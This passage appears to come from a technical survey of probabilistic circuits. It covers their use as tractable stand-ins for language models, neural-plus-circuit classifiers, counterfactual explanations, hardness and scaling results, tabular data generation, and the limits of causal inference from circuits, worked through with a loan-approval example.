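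Their own system, LTLA, uses the language model's activations to predict the current hidden state and uses the hidden Markov model only for the future. This lowered perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 10–15% overall and by 60% for the next token. The 12-bit limit still applies. And since the network predicts the hidden state afresh at each step, its predictions at successive steps need not fit one joint distribution, so the hybrid loses some of the coherence that makes circuits attractive. Steering improved only slightly, with toxic continuations for 1.5% of prompts, against 1.6% for TRACE in its strictest setting.

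A stand-in can also match the neural network well on one kind of text and poorly on others. *Learning Structured Reasoning via Tractable Trajectory Control* (2026) deliberately overfits a hidden Markov model to the mathematics problems used to train a language model, by sampling 1,000 continuations for each of 2,000 problem prefixes. This improved control on those problems, where the system needs it, but queries about other kinds of text would be much less reliable.

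### Measuring the gap

One test compares the log-probabilities that the language model and the hidden Markov model assign to held-out text sampled from the language model. Both can compute the exact probability of a complete sequence of tokens. Subtracting the hidden Markov model's log-probability from the language model's and averaging over many samples gives an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the language model to the hidden Markov model. The hidden Markov model is trained to minimize this divergence. Zhang and colleagues tracked the hidden Markov model's log-probabilities while training GeLaTo, and the generated sentences improved as these rose.

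When the average gap D is measured in natural logarithms, Pinsker's inequality guarantees that the two models' probabilities for any event differ by at most √(D/2). Suppose a stand-in for the loan table treated group, income and approval as independent. D would be 0.164, so no probability could be off by more than 0.286. For the event that an applicant is in group 1 and approved, the error would be 0.444 − 0.348 = 0.096.

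For text, this limit soon becomes useless because D grows with length. The results for LTLA imply that the plain hidden Markov model's gap was at least 0.1 per token, since replacing it improved the predictions by that much. At 0.1 per token, D reaches 2 after 20 tokens, and the limit is then 1, which is too high to rule anything out.

The examiner therefore also needs to test specific events. For a given prompt, they can generate 10,000 continuations with the language model, count how many mention income, and compare that share with the hidden Markov model's exact answer. If 500 do, the language model's estimated probability is 5%, with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points, so an answer of 8% from the hidden Markov model would clearly be wrong. The examiner should repeat this for many prompts, including pairs that differ in one important word, such as "coach" and "employee". The events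 tested should resemble the one the examiner ultimately wants to ask about.

This test fails for rare events, where an exact query would save the most work. If an event appears in none of the 10 million texts used to fit TRACE's hidden Markov model, the query's result depends on the model's assumptions about hidden states. The examiner can check that result only with the error-prone sampling methods for rare outputs.

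### Reasoning from recognized attributes

The second design avoids the problem of fidelity because the circuit is part of the model that makes the prediction. In the Neural Probabilistic Circuits of Chen and colleagues, a neural network looks at an image x and gives probabilities for the values of K named attributes, a_1 to a_K, such as colour and shape. A circuit holds a joint distribution over the attributes and the class y. The probability of a class is

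P(y | x) = Σ P(y | a_1, …, a_K) · P(a_1 | x) · … · P(a_K | x),

where the sum covers every combination of attribute values. The circuit supplies the first factor and the network supplies the others.

Suppose a network reads a scanned loan application and gives a probability of 0.9 that the applicant is in group 1 and 0.8 that their income is high. The four combinations then have probabilities of 0.72, 0.18, 0.08 and 0.02, and the loan circuit gives them approval probabilities of 0.847, 0.58, 0.58 and 0.211. The weighted sum is 0.765.

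The formula assumes that the attributes contain everything in the image that matters for the class, and that they are independent of each other once the image is known. Chen and colleagues call both assumptions mild, but the second can fail when an image is unclear. If a blurred sign is equally likely to be a red circle or a blue triangle, the formula gives a probability of one quarter to a red triangle, even though the sign cannot be one.

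A program can learn the circuit from data, or a person can write it as a list of rules, such as "a red circle with a slash means no entry", each weighted by how often it occurs. The rule-based circuit has one product node for each rule and a single sum node, so it is equivalent to a probability table without the empty rows, and anyone can read it one rule at a time. Training adjusts the network and the circuit together to improve the final predictions, but this could also make the attribute probabilities stop matching the attributes they are named after.

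Chen and colleagues offer two kinds of explanation. One is the most probable explanation, the combination of attributes that contributes most to the predicted class. For the scanned application, this is group 1 with a high income, which contributes 0.610 of the 0.765. Finding this combination is hard for circuits without determinism, so the program tries every combination, which is practical when there are few attributes.

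For a wrong prediction, the counterfactual explanation is the set of attribute probabilities that would make the correct class as probable as possible. This definition is weak because it does not require the new probabilities to be close to the old ones. The maximum always lies at the single combination of attributes for which the circuit gives the class its highest probability. For approval, that is group 1 with a high income, whatever the application contains. The exact answer is therefore the same for every image of a class (apart from ties), and the image matters only because the search starts from the network's original probabilities and may stop early. A counterfactual defined as the smallest change that would correct the prediction would tell a user more about the particular mistake.

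The table compares the paired model's accuracy, in per cent, with that of an ordinary neural network and a concept bottleneck model. The concept bottleneck model is an earlier design that also recognizes named concepts but combines them with a linear layer.

| Model | Sum of two digits | Traffic signs | Faces | Animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 99.06 | 99.94 | 36.96 | 93.35 |
| Learned circuit | 99.17 | 99.89 | 33.74 | 87.28 |
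| Rule-based circuit | 99.19 | 99.94 | 31.73 | 68.52 |
| Concept bottleneck | 98.61 | 99.81 | 16.55 | 82.29 |

The circuits match the ordinary network on digits and signs. The rule-based circuit's lead on signs is 0.005 percentage points, less than one image in a test set of about 3,900. On animals, even the better circuit makes almost twice as many mistakes as the ordinary network, though Chen and colleagues describe the gaps on faces and animals as small. The circuits beat the concept bottleneck on every dataset except animals, where the rule-based circuit falls well behind.

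An error bound shows how mistakes in the parts affect the whole. It uses total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If e_k is the network's average error on attribute k and e_c is the circuit's error, then

overall error ≤ e_1 + … + e_K + 2·e_c.

The attributes' combined error is at most the sum of their separate errors, and passing it through the circuit cannot increase it. The circuit's own error counts twice because it can affect both marginals in the conditional. With four attributes each off by 0.02 and a circuit off by 0.03, the class probabilities are off by at most 0.14 on average. The bound holds only under the two assumptions above, and computing it would require the true distributions. In practice, it shows that improving any one part lowers the limit on the total error.

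How the network recognizes the attributes remains opaque. It might output "white" for a polar bear because it detects snow, and the circuit's explanation would still include the colour white. On faces, most of the mistakes must come from recognition, because the researchers defined the 127 classes as combinations of the attributes, so a correct list of attributes would determine the class. However, each attribute has a name, unlike a latent variable in a circuit, so people can test it against labelled images. Chen and colleagues propose measuring the share of correct predictions whose most probable explanation matches the labels. Finding out why the network detected a colour or a shape would still require the methods for explaining neural networks.

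### Keeping counterfactuals plausible

A circuit can also help explain another model without imitating it or becoming part of it. A counterfactual explanation usually states a small change to the input that would have changed the output. The smallest such change may describe a person who hardly ever occurs, as can the altered inputs that LIME and Anchors use. To avoid this, Němeček, Pevný and Mareček (2024), in *Generating Likely Counterfactuals Using Sum-Product Networks*, fit a circuit to the data and search for a small change that produces a record with high probability.

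Černý, Němeček and colleagues (2025), in *Plausible Counterfactual Explanations of Recommendations*, adapted the method to recommendations. Their program looks for the past purchases or reviews that a user would have to remove for an item to drop out of the top 5 or 10. It can run without the circuit, reward likely records, or require a record to be at least as likely as the median training record. On reviews of local businesses, rewarding likely records raised the average log-probability of the records from −103 to −89, but also raised the average number of removals from 1.7 to 2.7. Requiring records to meet the median raised the log-probability to −78 and the number of removals to 4.2, and the program found no explanation for 14% of the items. The median is a demanding standard, since about half of the real users in the training data would not meet it.

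The probabilities come from the circuit's model of users, while the effect on the recommendation is computed from the recommender itself, a simple linear model in these tests. The explanation is therefore faithful to the recommender even if the circuit models users poorly, though it may then be less plausible than it seems.

Twenty people also rated explanations of shop offers based on their own card payments, on a scale from 1 to 6. All five versions of the method averaged above 4, but a higher probability under the circuit did not make the explanations more sensible to them. Among the three versions that only had to lower an offer's score, people rated the one without a circuit significantly higher than the two with one. Between the two that had to push an offer down the ranking, the circuit made no significant difference. The preferred version also gave the shortest explanations, with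 3.0 shops on average, and several people said they found short lists clearer.

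## What tractability costs and what exact answers cannot tell

A circuit can represent any distribution over finitely many discrete values, because a sum node can have one product node for every row of the joint table. This circuit has 32 edges for the three loan variables and about 22 million for 20 yes/no variables, so it is no smaller than the table. Researchers therefore compare types of model by how small they can be for a given distribution, a property called expressive efficiency. The conditions that make queries tractable limit this efficiency. Some distributions with a short description of another kind need an exponentially large circuit.

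### Why accepting a small error does not help

Leland and Choi (2025), in *On the Hardness of Approximating Distributions with Probabilistic Circuits*, asked whether circuits could stay small if people accepted a small error. They measured error by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give the same event. For any error below 1/4, they proved that it is NP-hard to approximate an arbitrary distribution with any model that computes marginals tractably, including types not yet invented.

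The proof turns a logical formula f over several yes/no variables into a distribution over those variables and one more, Y. The distribution is uniform over the records in which either Y=1 and f is true, or Y=0 and all the other variables are 1. If no assignment makes f true, the only possible record has Y=0, so P(Y=1) = 0. If k assignments make f true, P(Y=1) = k/(k+1), which is at least 1/2. An approximation of P(Y=1) with an error below 1/4 would be below 1/4 in the first case and above 1/4 in the second. It would therefore determine whether f can be satisfied, which is an NP-complete problem.

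Leland and Choi conclude that circuits of polynomial size cannot approximate every distribution this closely unless P = NP. Their proof is strictly about the difficulty of constructing the circuit, so a small circuit might exist that no fast program could find. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and a lender's records need not contain a hard logical problem. It does not rule out fast methods that allow larger errors, a possibility they leave open.

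Leland and Choi's second theorem concerns determinism and does not depend on whether P = NP. It uses a square grid of 0s and 1s. A grid passes the row test if an odd number of its rows have a count of 1s divisible by 3, and the column test is the same for columns. A small decomposable circuit can give positive probability to exactly the grids that pass at least one test, with one branch for the row test and another for the column test. Some grids pass both, so the circuit is not deterministic. They prove that any deterministic, decomposable circuit that approximates this distribution with an error below about 1/16 must grow exponentially with the width of the grid. Someone who needs exact most probable explanations may therefore need a much larger circuit than someone who needs only marginals.

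A circuit with a small total error can still give some inaccurate answers. If the total variation distance is 0.001, an event with a true probability of 0.0001 could have a probability of 0.0011 under the circuit, which is 11 times the true value. Probabilities conditioned on rare events can be similarly inaccurate, because computing them involves dividing by a small number. Leland and Choi prove that if every marginal is accurate in relative terms, the total variation distance must be small, but that the converse is false.

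### Larger circuits for text and images

Until recently, a more practical obstacle was that circuits ran slowly on graphics processors. These processors work best on regular blocks of numbers, but circuits often have sparse, irregular connections. PyJuice, a program that Liu, Ahmed and Van den Broeck published in 2024, runs more of the calculation in parallel. According to the headline of HackerNoon's *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits with PyJuice*, a repost of their paper, PyJuice makes training 100 times faster and uses 5 times less memory, but the headline does not name the programs used for comparison. Suresh, Sidheekh and colleagues (2025), in *Tractable Sharpness-Aware Learning of Probabilistic Circuits*, cite the PyJuice paper as evidence that people can train circuits with hundreds of millions of parameters.

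In *Scaling Probabilistic Circuits via Monarch Matrices*, Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of weights instead. A hidden Markov model with h hidden states normally has h² transition weights. They write each state as a pair of numbers, (i, j), and let each transition change first i and then j, which takes about 2h^1.5 weights. With 262,144 states, the number of weights falls from 69 billion to 268 million, and the memory needed for training falls from 288 to 65 gigabytes. The restricted model cannot represent every pattern of transitions, but it can have many more states for the same number of weights. Their largest text model had 524,288 states, 16 times as many as their largest ordinary model.

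The table compares these Monarch circuits with earlier circuits and with neural models on the same test sets. Lower numbers are better. "At most" marks models for which only an upper bound is available.

| Test set | Measure | Earlier circuit | Monarch circuit | Neural models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| text8 (characters) | Bits per character | 1.69 | 1.57 | At most 1.61 (D3PM), at most 1.47 (SEDD) |
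| One Billion Word (tokens) | Perplexity | 321 | 190 | At most 138 (D3PM), at most 40 (SEDD) |
| ImageNet, 32 × 32 pixels | Bits per colour value | 5.08 | 4.62 | 4.28 (RealNVP), 4.09 (Glow), 3.72 (VDM) |
| ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | Bits per colour value | 5.05 | 4.33 | 3.98 (RealNVP), 3.81 (Glow), 3.40 (VDM) |

On single characters, the circuit performs similarly to the diffusion models and generates text about 200 times faster than D3PM. On whole tokens it does much worse, with nearly five times SEDD's perplexity. The neural models date from 2017 to 2024 and none is a large language model like those used today, so the circuit is even further behind current systems.

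The image results look close only because the table gives bits per colour value. A 32 × 32 image has 3,072 such values, so a difference of 0.9 bits from VDM adds up to about 2,765 bits per image. Part of this gap may arise because Zhang and colleagues divided each image into patches of 8 × 8 pixels and modelled each patch separately, so the circuit could not learn that an edge in one patch continues in the next. Ponsford (2026), in *Tabular Data Generation with Probabilistic Circuits*, judges that images sampled from circuits are not good and doubts that improving the bits per value achieves much.

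Adding more states to a circuit helps less and less. Zhang and colleagues found that ordinary circuits for images soon stopped improving as they grew, while Monarch circuits kept improving because they could grow further with the same amount of computation. In a trained Monarch circuit for text, the program could skip up to 90% of the hidden states without a significant loss of accuracy. Much of the added capacity therefore does little for any one text. Sidheekh and Natarajan write that larger circuits are harder to optimize and have many redundant parameters.

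Part of the limit comes from training. One Monarch design with 32,768 states scored 1.88 bits per character when training started from random weights. The score improved to 1.81 when Zhang and colleagues trained three small circuits and multiplied them to get the starting weights. The design and size were the same, so the first circuit could have represented a better distribution than the one it learned.

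### Tables, where circuits are competitive

Circuits do much better on tables. *A Sobering Look at Tabular Data Generation via Probabilistic Circuits* (Scassola, Ponsford and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits match or outperform diffusion models on standard benchmarks using a fraction of the compute. A later preprint, *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026), adds a comparison with foundation models. These are neural networks that are trained once on millions of artificial tables and then take a new table as input. They can predict any column, so they can generate a record one column at a time.

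The comparison covers five large tables, with about 8,000 to 65,000 training rows, and 24 small ones with at most 2,000 rows in total. Drawing each column independently gives a generation score of 0, and real records score 1. For label prediction, always giving the overall class frequencies scores 0, and perfect predictions score 1. The table uses the setting at which each model did best overall.

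| Model | Generation, large | Generation, small | Prediction, large | Prediction, small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 0.42 |
| TabSyn (diffusion) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| TabDiff (diffusion) | 0.86 | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| TabICL (foundation model) | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| TabPFN (foundation model) | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| XGBoost (classifier only) | – | – | 0.49 | 0.60 |

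On large tables, the circuit was the best generator in this comparison. With longer training, TabDiff reached 0.90 against a circuit's 0.87, but this took roughly 1,000 times as many arithmetic operations and 650 seconds instead of 20. On small tables, the circuit was the worst at prediction and well behind the foundation models at generation. The researchers tested their own version of the circuit, which differs from Scassola and colleagues' original in its layers and data preparation, so the original might do better.

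Circuits predict labels less well than XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, so a lender might keep a circuit for queries and use XGBoost for decisions. This pair did better than the circuit alone in tests by d'Hondt and colleagues. But the two models can disagree about an applicant, and then the circuit's probability of approval no longer explains the decision.

The weak results on small tables are partly due to overfitting, where a model fits accidental features of its training records. Circuits with 64 hidden states per column scored 0.68 for generation on these tables, while circuits with 256 scored only 0.63. On the large tables, the largest circuits, with 4,096 states, did best.

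Suresh and colleagues attribute overfitting to sharp optima, where a small change in the weights greatly reduces the fit. Weights at such an optimum are unlikely to fit new records well, because these differ slightly from the training records. For neural networks, measuring this sharpness exactly usually takes too much computation. In a circuit, the root's value is linear in each weight, so the second derivative of the log-probability with respect to a weight is minus the square of the first derivative. One backward pass gives all the first derivatives. For the record 111 in the loan circuit, the first derivative with respect to the weight of kind A is 0.504 / 0.3048 = 1.65, and the second is −2.73.

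Suresh and colleagues measure sharpness by adding up the second derivatives over all weights and records, and they penalize it during training. They report that this reduces overfitting, especially when data are limited. Earlier remedies include randomly switching off parts of the circuit during training, removing redundant branches, and slightly blurring the training records. None of these methods adds information that the records lack, so someone with 500 records may still do better with a small circuit.

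### Giving up some queries for accuracy

Relaxing the conditions that limit a circuit can also improve it. In an ordinary circuit, the weights of a sum node are the same for every record. *Probabilistic Neural Circuits* (Zuidberg Dos Martires, 2024) orders the variables and uses a neural network to set each sum node's weights from the values of earlier variables. If the weights don't depend on those values, the result is an ordinary circuit.

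Suppose the order is G, H, L, and a sum node for L has two inputs with approval probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. For a high earner in group 1, the network could give the first input a weight of 0.933, which produces the loan table's approval probability of 0.847. For a low earner outside group 1, a weight of 0.138 produces 0.211. With more variables, the network could capture dependencies that an ordinary circuit would need very many branches to represent.

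This model can still compute the probability of a complete record in one pass. It can also sum out variables at the end of the order. Summing out L means setting its inputs to 1, and the node then returns 1 because its weights add up to 1 whatever the network outputs. Summing out G or H is harder because the weights for L depend on their values, so the network has to run once for each combination. The probability of a high income given the group is therefore easy to compute, but the overall approval rate generally is not. With 30 yes/no variables before L, computing that rate directly would take over a billion runs.

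Probabilistic neural circuits thus lie between ordinary circuits and autoregressive models. They represent a single joint distribution, so their answers cannot contradict each other, but the builder has to choose the order to suit the users' questions. Sidheekh and Natarajan describe a related design, conditional sum-product networks, in which the weights depend on features outside the modelled distribution. A lender could use one to query income and approval for a known group, but not to find how common each group is.

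### Exact answers from a model too large to follow

A circuit usually has to be larger to be more accurate, and its size makes it harder to understand. The largest Monarch model uses about 800 million weights for each character of text. A person doing one multiplication per second without stopping would need about 25 years to work through the calculation for one character.

Circuits for tabular data become unreadable well before that. In the type that d'Hondt and colleagues used, each column has a hidden variable. The hidden variables form a tree, and a table of weights connects each neighbouring pair. With 15 columns and 64 states per hidden variable, the circuit has 14 weight tables of 4,096 weights each, or about 57,000 weights. With 4,096 states, it has about 235 million. The smaller model scores almost as well on the large tables (0.854 against 0.870 for generation, and 0.447 against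 0.458 for prediction), but 57,000 weights are still too many for anyone to read.

A circuit's size also limits which queries people can run in practice. Marginals remain fast to compute, but the time needed to multiply two circuits, or to search one for discrimination patterns, can grow with the square of the size. For a circuit with 235 million weights, the square is about 5.5 × 10^16. A query that takes quadratic time is still tractable by definition, but few people have the computing power to run it on a circuit this large.

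### When an exact answer is wrong about the world

A circuit's answer is exact for the distribution it learned, which may differ from the real one because the model fits poorly, there are too few records, or the records are unrepresentative. Tests by d'Hondt and colleagues show how large the first two effects can be. Their circuits computed the exact conditional probability of each label given the other columns. The average gap between how confident the predictions were and how often they were right was 1.3 percentage points on large tables and 7.8 on small ones.

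Finding misfit requires a test that a bad model would fail. On the large tables, records generated by drawing each column independently still scored 0.80 on a measure of how well they match the dependence between pairs of columns, while real records scored 0.99. Scassola and colleagues found that some other popular measures give such records nearly perfect scores. A stricter test trains a classifier to distinguish generated records from real ones. The independent columns scored 0.02, the best circuit 0.79 and real records 0.996, where 1 means that the classifier cannot tell the two apart. The circuit had learned most of the structure, but the classifier could still detect differences.

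The examiner can check which columns the classifier uses to tell generated records from real ones. If it relies on income and age, for example, the circuit probably models the relationship between them poorly, and its answers to queries about them are less trustworthy. Another test is to train a classifier on generated records and evaluate it on real ones, which shows whether the circuit has learned how the label depends on the other columns.

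Sparse data can make a precise answer meaningless. High earners outside group 1 are 14% of applicants, so a lender with 50 records would have about seven of them. If their true approval rate is 0.58, the observed rate would have a standard error of 0.19, and a circuit fitted to those records could easily return 0.43 or 0.71. With 5,000 records, the standard error would be 0.02. The circuit returns a single number in both cases. To estimate the uncertainty, the examiner can repeatedly resample the records with replacement, refit the circuit and rerun the query. If the answers range from 0.4 to 0.8, the data don't justify reporting any of them to three decimal places.

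Neither test can detect a bias that affects all the records. Suppose a branch lost half its files on refused applicants. A circuit that fitted the remaining files perfectly would give an overall approval rate of 0.73 instead of 0.58, and a rate of 0.51 instead of 0.34 for applicants outside group 1. Both wrong answers would match held-out records from the same files. To find the error, the lender needs outside information, such as a count of all applications the branch received.

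Some answers are still correct despite this bias. Whether a file went missing depended only on the decision, so group 1 still makes up 0.766 of approved applicants and 0.371 of refused applicants. If the lender knows how many refusals are missing, it can combine these conditional probabilities with the correct approval rate to recover the original table. This requires knowing why the records are missing, which the circuit cannot determine from the remaining records.

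### Association and cause

Even a circuit that matches the population perfectly does not determine what would happen if someone changed a variable. The loan circuit gives P(L=1 | G=0) = 0.34, the approval rate among applicants outside group 1. The same joint distribution is compatible with several values of P(L=1 | do(G=0)), the approval rate if an intervention placed every applicant outside group 1.

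| Causal assumption | P(L=1 &#124; do(G=0)) |
|---|---|
| Group affects income and approval, and they share no other causes with it | 0.34 |
| Income affects group, both affect approval, and there are no hidden common causes | 0.395 |
| A hidden trait affects all three, and group affects nothing | 0.58 |

In the second case, the intervention does not change anyone's income, so half of the applicants still have a high income. The answer is 0.5 × 0.58 + 0.5 × 0.211 = 0.395. No query on the joint distribution can determine which row is right. Entering a different group into the circuit shows how the circuit's answer changes. It shows how the lender's decision would change only if the lender uses the circuit to decide.

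Papantonis and Belle (2020), in *Interventions and Counterfactuals in Tractable Probabilistic Models*, tested whether causes can be read from a circuit's graph. They used a published method for converting sum-product networks into Bayesian networks, which turns each sum node into a hidden variable and draws arrows from it to the observed variables in its scope. An intervention on G removes the arrows that point to G. No arrows lead from G to other variables, so their distributions don't change. For the loan circuit, P(L=1 | do(G=0)) is therefore 0.58, the ordinary marginal.

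Papantonis and Belle prove that this happens for every sum-product network converted in this way, and for deterministic ones under a similar conversion. All dependence in the converted graph comes from hidden causes, so its answer of 0.58 results from the conversion method and is not evidence that group has no effect on approval.

They found that interventions can do slightly more in probabilistic sentential decision diagrams, a type of circuit that chooses its branches by logical conditions on the observed variables. Their algorithm creates a new variable for each part of the circuit's logical formula, with arrows from the smaller parts to the larger ones. Intervening on an original variable again leaves the other original variables unchanged. Intervening on a new variable can have an effect, but that effect follows from the logic of the formula. For example, if a part means "high income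 and group 1", forcing it to be true affects the larger statements that contain it, which does little to help someone asking what would happen to an applicant.

This argument covers only particular conversions of circuits learned from ordinary data, so it does not rule out circuits built for causal questions. Zečević and colleagues proposed interventional sum-product networks in 2021. In these networks, a neural network receives a causal graph with the intervention already applied and sets the parameters of a circuit, which answers queries about the distribution under that intervention. Training requires data from interventions, which can come from experiments or simulations.

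*Compositional Probabilistic and Causal Inference using Tractable Circuit Models* takes another approach, in which the causal assumptions determine a formula and the circuit evaluates it. If income is the only common cause of group and approval, the formula is the sum used for the table's second row:

P(L=1 | do(G=0)) = Σ_h P(H=h) · P(L=1 | G=0, H=h).

The sum has two terms if there is one yes/no variable to adjust for, but over a billion if there are 30, so a circuit has to compute it by multiplying and dividing whole distributions. This requires compatible circuits that remain deterministic after some variables are summed out, which is similar to what marginal MAP requires. The calculation is then exact, but the result can still be wrong if the lender has overlooked a common cause, such as the applicant's neighbourhood.

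An experiment could avoid some of these assumptions. If the lender's staff decide from written applications, a researcher could send them otherwise identical applications with the entry for group chosen at random. The difference in approval rates would estimate the effect of that entry on their decisions, even if group is related to other attributes among real applicants.
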